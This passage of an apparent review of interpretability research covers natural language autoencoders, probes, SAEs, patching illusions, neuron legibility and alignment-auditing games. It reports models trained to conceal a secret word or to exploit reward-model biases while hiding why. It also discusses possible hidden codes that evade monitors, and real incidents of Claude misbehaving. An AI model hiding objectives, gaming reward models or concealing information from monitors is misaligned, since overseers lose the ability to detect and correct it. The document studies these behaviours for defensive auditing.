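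Another worry is that the two halves of an NLA might develop a code. The verbaliser could, for example, use particular turns of phrase to convey facts that an ordinary reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes should disrupt a code that depends on exact wording or order, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Condensing each description to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, as expected when information is lost.

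The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Statements about a text's theme were right more often than those about names or quotations, and statements repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes and repeated claims, then testing any hypothesis by other means.

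They expected that training might make false statements less common. Deleting a single true statement from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a single false one, so training should favour true statements. Yet the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. A false statement related to the text was also more useful to the reconstructor than an unrelated false one. For example, an NLA that names the wrong Korean source has still indicated that the text is about Korean history.

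### Why better reconstruction does not remove false details

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split each description into separate claims and compare each claim with the text the original model had read. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. The descriptions were still informative, since another language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

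In one case the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained several other names, including "Tracy Ellzell". The invented surname resembles the real one, so it may well have helped the reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the same kind of effect, in which reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

The figures of 76% to 93% probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activations, because a description may correctly report what the model expects to come next without being supported by the text so far. This doesn't explain "Tracy Ellzell", though.

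Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs for three models, and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead found that the rate stayed flat in Claude models. The two groups used different models, judges and measures, so both results may be right. Training did not make the claims more accurate in either study.

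One cause may be that the reconstructor has to commit to a single guess. Activations in an NLA have a length of 1, so each is a direction. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the lowest error the reconstructor can expect is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. These directions average to zero, so the expected error is 2. Describing it truthfully as "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero. The expected error is still 2, so the verbaliser gets no credit for the information.

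Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards the verbaliser when the description helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as "right". Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims on all three models, and its descriptions were about as useful for prediction.

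| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

This is an improvement, but well over half of the claims still lacked support. Flow-NLA's training rewards predicting the activation and never compares the claims with the text.

### Does a description add anything to the prompt?

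Even an accurate description of an activation might only repeat information already in the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not from black-box access. The paper studies two forerunners of today's oracles, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, while LIT trains the copy to answer questions.

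The test questions came from earlier studies of these methods. For example, a model processed a text about the United States, and the verbaliser had to name the country's currency from the model's activations. Li and colleagues added a comparison that the earlier studies lacked. They gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no activations.

| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
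|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The numbers are average accuracies over six kinds of question. Neither method beat the copy that read the text. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This did about as well as LIT on most of the questions. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by inferring the content of the text and answering from its own general knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser and the model under study different knowledge, the answers often reflected the verbaliser's knowledge instead.

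These results show that the older tests could not establish what people had used them to establish. They don't show that activations contain nothing beyond the prompt. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes the distinction precise with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If Y is a fact that the transcript T settles, *h* an activation and Z a description of it, then

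I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

The description can't contain more information about Y than the activation does, and the activation can't contain more than the transcript. But an activation also depends on the model's weights, so it can reveal facts about the model itself, such as a habit it acquired in training, that the transcript doesn't.

A fair test therefore needs information that is in the weights but not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues adapted one from Li and colleagues. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked an oracle for the person's favourite food. The oracle had learned from the original model, which had never seen the biographies. It gave the right answer about 14% of the time on open-weight models, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku. So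 oracles can convey some information that is privileged in the sense that it isn't in the prompt. But the open-weight models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so anyone who could question the models would have learned more that way.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) reports stronger evidence for NLAs. It first tests whether NLAs can describe the result of arithmetic on activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should come out close to "queen". At the best position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, although the NLAs had been trained only on single activations.

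They then gave the same prompt to an original model and a version trained to conceal a secret word, and subtracted one model's activation from the other's. Both models read the same text, so the difference mostly reflects what the extra training changed. An NLA trained on the original model named the secret word for most of the altered models. It could do so even from positions before the user's message, where the altered model had not yet received a request or written anything. Neither the prompt nor the NLA's training indicated which word was secret, so the word must have come from the activations. The method requires a copy of the model from before the secret training, which an outside investigator may not have.

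### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description can contain privileged information and still misstate what the model does with it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. They imagine a description that makes two claims about an activation, that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the reconstruction score.

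Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the model's choices in the experiments with edited descriptions, where changing "reward" to "penalty" changed what the model chose. But they point out that the activation could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, and that steering would have the same effect in each case. They also note that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the text when testing which statements helped the reconstructor, so it is still unknown whether claims about the model's reasoning help it.

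Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated reconstruction as proof and recommend checking what an NLA suggests by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest where NLAs would be most useful, for example when a model may be hiding an objective and nobody knows the right answer. They propose editing a claim about the model's reasoning to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. This would expose claims that predict the wrong behaviour, though it wouldn't settle whether a state is really a belief.

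Denamganaï gives a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalised", and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction score would be the same, but a human reader would draw the opposite conclusion. The same holds for any consistent relabelling, so even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean.

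Such an extreme case is unlikely because the warm start begins with ordinary English. But an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, raises the same concern. They started an NLA with implausible descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. Yet a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

Denamganaï then measured how well a reader can use the descriptions to tell true accounts from false ones. A language model wrote short true statements about real conversations with chatbots, then made up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two details. A judge model had to pick the true version using an NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation. The score is the share of false versions that rank below the true one. Since clues in the wording can help the judge, Denamganaï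 also measured a floor by giving it the description of a different conversation. The gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right description covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, a gain of 12%. The gain was about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, and 92% to 100% for a judge with the transcript. Judges using the NLA descriptions did much better when they only had to identify which conversation a statement came from, which is consistent with the advice to read the descriptions for themes.

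An activation oracle did no better than the NLAs, gaining 19% on Gemma, and the logit lens gained at most 7%. The test was difficult for the oracle because it received only the request "Describe this text" and an activation from a layer it was not trained on. The test may also have been difficult for all the methods, because a single activation need not contain every detail of a conversation. A linear probe on the same Qwen activations gained only 17%.

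A second experiment avoids this last difficulty and bears more directly on how a model reasons. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with planted hints, like those used to test chains of thought, and had them answer with a single letter. In some cases the hint had changed the answer, and in others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike, but running each question without the hint shows whether the hint changed the answer. A linear probe could detect this difference in the activations. Judges who used the NLA descriptions, which never mentioned the hint, recovered little of this information, and they did little better with text from the oracle or the logit lens.

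## When does seeing activations amount to understanding them?

A linear probe in Denamganaï's last experiment detected when a planted hint had changed a model's answer, but it did not show how. Recording more of what happens inside a model may not be enough to explain this. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a similar assumption about the brain, that enough data will lead to an understanding of how it works. They applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor that engineers already understood.

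Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early Apple and Atari computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, so they had a complete and exact record of its activity. In one experiment, they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each transistor is just a switch that helps with some simple operation, such as adding two bits, and that game happened to need the operation when the others did not. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might mistakenly conclude that these parts were responsible for a particular game, such as Donkey Kong.

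Jonas and Kording found many real patterns in the data but did not learn how the processor handles information. Engineers understand the 6502 because they can describe it at a higher level, as registers, an arithmetic unit and a set of instructions. Nobody designed the corresponding parts of a language model, so researchers have to find a useful level of description as well as label what they see.

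### Four claims about one piece of information

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide loan applications, and an auditor with white-box access suspects that the language of the application affects the decisions. The auditor might make any of four claims, each harder to establish than the one above it.

| Claim | What would support it | Tools that can help |
|---|---|---|
| The language can be decoded from the activations | A classifier identifies it on new applications, and does much worse on a meaningless control task | Linear probes, SAEs, activation oracles, NLAs |
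| The model uses the language | Changing this information in the activations changes the decision, and other changes of the same size don't | Patching and steering, with gradients as a rough guide |
| Knowing this predicts decisions on new applications | Forecasts made in advance turn out right, including on unusual applications | Any of the above, plus new behavioural tests |
| Nothing else of importance affects the decision | The explanation alone reproduces the model's decisions, and no rival explanation does as well | Attribution graphs give partial evidence, but no current tool is enough for a large model |

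How much we need to understand about activations depends on the purpose. A monitor for dangerous requests can work if it can detect the danger from activations and stays accurate on new requests, even if the model doesn't use that information. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour by editing activations has to know which information the model uses. Certifying that a model has no hidden objective requires knowing that the explanation leaves out nothing important.

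### Decodable but unused

Suppose the loan model's activation at some layer has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the applicant earns at least €40,000 and −1 otherwise. The second is 1 if the form is in French and −1 if it is in German. The later layers compute a score and approve the loan if it is positive:

score = 4 × (first number) + 0 × (second number)

The auditor trains a linear probe for the language and gets the weights (0, 3) and a bias of zero.

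| Income | Language | Activation | Probe's probability of French | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | French | (1, 1) | 0.95 | 4 |
| High | German | (1, −1) | 0.05 | 4 |
| Low | French | (−1, 1) | 0.95 | −4 |
| Low | German | (−1, −1) | 0.05 | −4 |

The probe identifies the language every time, but the score never depends on the language. If the auditor changes the second number from 1 to −1 and lets the model continue, the decision stays the same.

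The problem is worse if income and language are correlated. If 90% of the French forms and 10% of the German ones come from people who earn at least €40,000, the probe's prediction of the language will match the model's decision 90% of the time. An auditor who reads only activations could easily conclude that the model discriminates by language. The test with the changed number, however, covers only the decision, and the model may well use the language when it writes a letter to the applicant.

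Real networks also carry information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that probes could decode linguistic properties that were useless for this task.

A probe can also succeed largely by learning the task itself, rather than by reading out what the activations already represent. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 12, and trained a probe to predict these labels from activations. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang subtracted a probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on a real one and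 called the difference selectivity.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and also trained probes to predict labels assigned to words at random. A linear probe and a small neural network identified parts of speech about equally accurately, but the neural network was almost as good at predicting the random labels, so its success was weaker evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure also affected which layer seemed to represent grammar better. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second, but those on the second were much more selective, meaning that their accuracy on parts of speech exceeded their accuracy on random labels by a wider margin.

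Studies of SAEs need a control too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, which have learned nothing and cannot predict text. A language model then labelled the features, and the labels scored similarly for both kinds of network.

Even a random embedding matrix gives "Paris" a different list of numbers from other words, and random layers preserve some of that difference. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can therefore find a feature that responds to "Paris" in an untrained network. The label "Paris" is correct, but it describes the text, not anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline and measuring how abstract the features are. A feature for the word "Paris" should count as weaker evidence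 of learning than a feature for an argument that contradicts itself.

### Used, but how?

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment on multiple-choice questions in which researchers read a feature and then tested its role. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced the drop to an interaction between features that detect harm and a feature for refusal. This interaction stopped certain attention heads from attending to the correct option. Steering against the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

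If changing a feature in a model's activations corrects the model's wrong answers on dozens of different questions, that is strong evidence that the model uses the feature. Damaging an activation at random often changes a model's answers, but it would hardly ever correct so many.

In many cases the effect is smaller. Munigety found that switching off one name feature in GPT-2 small reduced the model's average lead for the right name by about 0.7 logits, from 3.73. Features that distinguished names more sharply tended to have less effect on the answer, with a correlation of −0.56. That figure comes from one small model, but it is a reason not to choose features for study just because they respond neatly. A feature's downstream connections may be a better guide, since a later edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that they predict whether steering with the feature will change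 behaviour.

Even a change that has exactly the expected effect can mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied patches that replace only one direction within an activation. Their simplest example is a network with three neurons that copies its input *x* to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first neuron contains *x* but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third copies *x* to the output.

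Suppose a researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with *x* = 3 into a run with *x* = 1. The activations are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), so they differ by (2, 0, 2). The component of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0) itself. Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch has changed the output from 1 to 3, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores *x*. But the direction leaves out the third neuron, the only one that normally affects the output. The patch used the difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

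Makelov and colleagues found similar effects when a language model completed sentences with the right name and when it recalled facts. In *A Reply to Makelov et al.*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because good explanations can meet it, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

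The reply is a good reason not to dismiss every patch that includes an unused component. The three-neuron example still suggests a useful check, which is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and patch again. Here that leaves only (0, 1, 0), and the second neuron is zero in both runs, so the patch now does nothing. Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 3) and an output of 3, as it should.

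### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

If the auditor thinks that the loan model uses income and ignores language, she can write down the decisions she expects on a hundred unusual forms before running it on them. An interpretation that holds only for the texts used to find it is of little use to her.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. They looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly in four datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme within one dataset but a different theme in another. A researcher who had used only one dataset would have been confident in a label that didn't describe what the neuron does in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to the datasets, each of which covers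 only a narrow range of English sentences, and recommended testing every hypothesis on several datasets.

Munigety's experiments on GPT-2 small show a different way a finding can fail. When the prompts had new wording, new names or unfamiliar content, the name features mostly kept responding as before, but switching them off had much less effect on the answer. The attention head that patching had identified was more reliable and still restored 96% of the gap between the two answers under new wording. A monitor that checked only whether the features were active would have missed the drop in their effect, which made them much less useful to a developer trying to control the model. Any reading also loses value as evidence if developers train the model against it, because the model may learn to change the reading while keeping the behaviour.

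### Is anything else going on?

A set of correct predictions can still leave most of an activation unexplained. The fifteen name features that Munigety studied accounted for only 31% of the variation in GPT-2's activations at the end of the prompt, although the model had just one simple task. The whole SAE accounted for 99.7%. But an SAE that accounts for most of the variation may still miss something important, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the model's output.

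A stricter test is to run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time made a model about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Published scores didn't reflect this because they weighted equal increases in prediction error equally. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the error takes more compute the lower it already is. Newer SAEs are better, but their reconstructions may still leave out what an auditor is looking for.

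A more basic difficulty is that several explanations may fit. Inputs and outputs often don't show which procedure a model follows, though it seems natural to expect that the activations would. For example, a network might answer 1 only if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It could compute "at least one" and "both", and answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could compute "A only" and "B only", and answer 1 if either is true.

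| A | B | At least one | Both | A only | B only | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate columns differ, so someone who can read the neurons should be able to tell the procedures apart. Reading them this way requires a cut-off for "true", because neurons contain fractions rather than just zeros and ones. Suppose one neuron has the values 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in the four rows. It computes "at least one" if the cut-off is 0.3 and "both" if the cut-off is 0.7.

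Méloux, Maniu and colleagues examined this problem systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. In a network that had learned the task above, dozens of subsets of the connections each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single subset could be interpreted as logic gates in many ways. When they began with an algorithm and looked for it in the activations, several algorithms passed the usual causal tests.

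They leave open whether this is a problem. Which of the surviving explanations is right matters mainly when their predictions differ on something a user cares about, such as the effect of a later change. The predictions of the two postcode models differed in this way for new income figures.

Tests of whether a model uses a proposed algorithm can be too easy to pass. Researchers match each of the algorithm's variables to some part of the model's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the model, and see whether the two still give the same answer. Most studies allow only linear matches. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any match, however complicated, then under reasonable assumptions every network can be matched to every algorithm.

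They also showed this in practice. Language models with random weights cannot correctly complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, but with a flexible enough mapping, they agreed perfectly with an algorithm that can. The agreement came from the mapping, much as neural-network probes could memorise Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

Requiring a linear match avoids this problem but assumes that models store information linearly. If a model stores something in another form, a linear match may miss the right algorithm. Researchers therefore need independent evidence about how models store information before they can say how good a match has to be.

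### The turn to practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs but became less optimistic about them during 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in prompts. A linear probe on the raw activations detected it almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompt not in its training data. Probes that could use only a few SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds.

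This result was disappointing because SAEs were supposed to separate an activation into the concepts a model uses. If they had done so, a few features for harmful intent should have carried over to new prompts at least as well as a probe that didn't use SAE features. SAEs may still be useful for finding things that nobody had thought to train a probe for.

In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had made a wider change over the previous year, from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on problems it thinks matter for making advanced AI go well. It would choose problems where its skills gave it an advantage and measure progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, the team's leader, recommended tasks that researchers can test on today's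 models and that stand in for important safety problems. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Some researchers think this gives up too early. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision*, one reader argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have done so before they had a theory. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging internal tools against black-box methods. It argues that research on internals has overhead that black-box methods don't, so the projects that survive will be those that outperform black-box methods, which may not be those that produce understanding.

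Both objections are partly right, since a test of usefulness can easily reject an idea that needs ten more years. But the field also needs a way to recognise bad explanations. Random networks produced features with plausible labels and matched an algorithm they could not carry out, so neither a sensible label nor a good fit is enough to show progress. Testing for improvement on a practical task at least avoids this problem, because a random network can't produce that improvement.

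Anthropic's team made a similar move. Lindsey writes that its long-term goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. By December 2026 the team had shifted towards work that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the decline in monitorability. Another was that Claude and other systems had behaved badly in real incidents, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team has kept some basic research, including work that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. That seems sensible, because the useful description of the 6502 was several levels above its transistors.

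### Are the neurons already legible?

In October 2026, while both teams were lowering their ambitions, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of about 26,000 words arguing that full understanding might be closer than people thought. The essay attacks a view Cammarata had helped to establish, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have too few neurons to give each concept its own.

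Much of the evidence for that view came from InceptionV1, an older network that recognises images. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. In another well-known case, the network seemed to spread information about cars into a group of neurons for dogs so that it could recover it later. Cammarata looked again and found that no later neuron uses that combination.

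Cammarata also trained versions of the network with a better architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after the architecture improved, with no change in size or training data. If a shortage of neurons made them hard to interpret, small networks should be much harder to interpret than large ones, but they were not across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, while the large ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is good evidence against the shortage explanation, at least for this type of network.

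The evidence about language models is more preliminary. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% have no known explanation. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using weaker tools on an older model.

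Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and treats it as a single job with offshoots. The account is plausible when researchers can watch the neuron develop during training. But an imaginative person can connect almost any two things, so the descriptions need a test other than whether they sound reasonable.

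*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports several such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks. AI agents ran experiments on the model's neurons and wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

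The last two results are more impressive, because random passages usually have nothing to do with a neuron's description and so are fairly easy to rule out. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions. One that responds mostly to Colorado, for example, occasionally responds to tornadoes.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached partly similar conclusions by looking at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based on its inputs didn't mention "John". The researchers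 found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

The number of neurons involved makes a complete explanation difficult. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the blocks that a token passed through, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a researcher or group writing as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to stay on in 23 open models to keep the error to the same rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token. An explanation of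 a single prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear label. By Bushnaq's argument, a 2.9% rise in error may also be a bigger loss than it looks.

Even if neurons were clear, we would still need probes, SAEs and NLAs, which mostly read the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably don't pack unrelated concepts together, because the interference would cause too much noise. But Linsefors expects such packing in the residual stream, where there is much more need for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons in 32 layers all add their results to the same 4,096 numbers.

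Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), praises Goodfire's work but points out that one of the original reasons to study a model's internals was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. The choice of prompts therefore matters a great deal, as it did for BERT's neurons. The reply also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models with secret architectures.

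Other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Nanda said it was interesting but did not change the big picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda thought the essay stretched the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata has said that some readers took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

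Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Hilton's figure is about how much of a model's computation anyone can explain, while Cammarata's is about how many of its parts have a describable job. Every transistor in the 6502 microprocessor has a simpler job than any of these neurons, and Jonas and Kording could observe all the transistors at once.

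## Can auditors find a planted objective, and do internal tools help them?

Jonas and Kording could tell that their methods had missed something because they already knew how the 6502 worked. Researchers can test auditing tools in the same way, by training a language model to have a hidden trait and asking investigators who don't know the trait to find it. Such a model is called a model organism, after the flies and mice biologists study in place of people. Three linked experiments have used this approach, and they give different impressions of how much internal tools help.

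### A model trained to please reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot with information about those mistakes could exploit them. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers turned Claude 3.5 Haiku into such a chatbot. They invented 52 reward-model biases, such as a tendency to give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, and trained the chatbot on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and never to reveal why.

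The model also exploited the other five biases and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. These behaviours have nothing in common except that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. This is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective rather than 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed.

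The teams tried many methods. Some catalogued the model's odd replies, and some prefilled its answer with the opening of a secret scratchpad, which occasionally led it to write that it should avoid mentioning reward models. One researcher on the fastest team finished in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features until they found one that responded to training documents about reward-model biases. After finding these documents, a team could read the full list of biases or ask the model for it.

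When the researchers put the same sentence into a search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, it found the documents just as well as the SAE had, without using the model's activations. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems misbehaving, so a match between them is weak evidence about the model's motives.

The SAE did better in a second comparison. A search for the text of an omelette recipe with chocolate in it returned only other recipes. But the SAE features active while the model wrote that recipe included some for reward-model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

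The SAE could therefore connect a behaviour to its cause, but all three winning teams relied on the training data. With only four teams, we can't be sure that the fourth failed because it lacked that data, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also notes that a real model's faults may not come from a small, readable set of documents.

### Playing again without the training data

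Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, researchers replaced them with a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and read SAE features. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that this agent found the planted objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

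That investigator's SAE was trained on text that included the documents about reward-model biases, and investigators failed when they used an SAE trained without those documents. The first SAE may have worked partly as another way of searching the training data.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage. They trained an SAE and an NLA on general text only, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original game. With the NLA but no training data, it found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other internal tools. The SAE revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of a reward-model bias.

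In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the activations. Some of these referred to the behaviour as a known reward-model bias, most often those from the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

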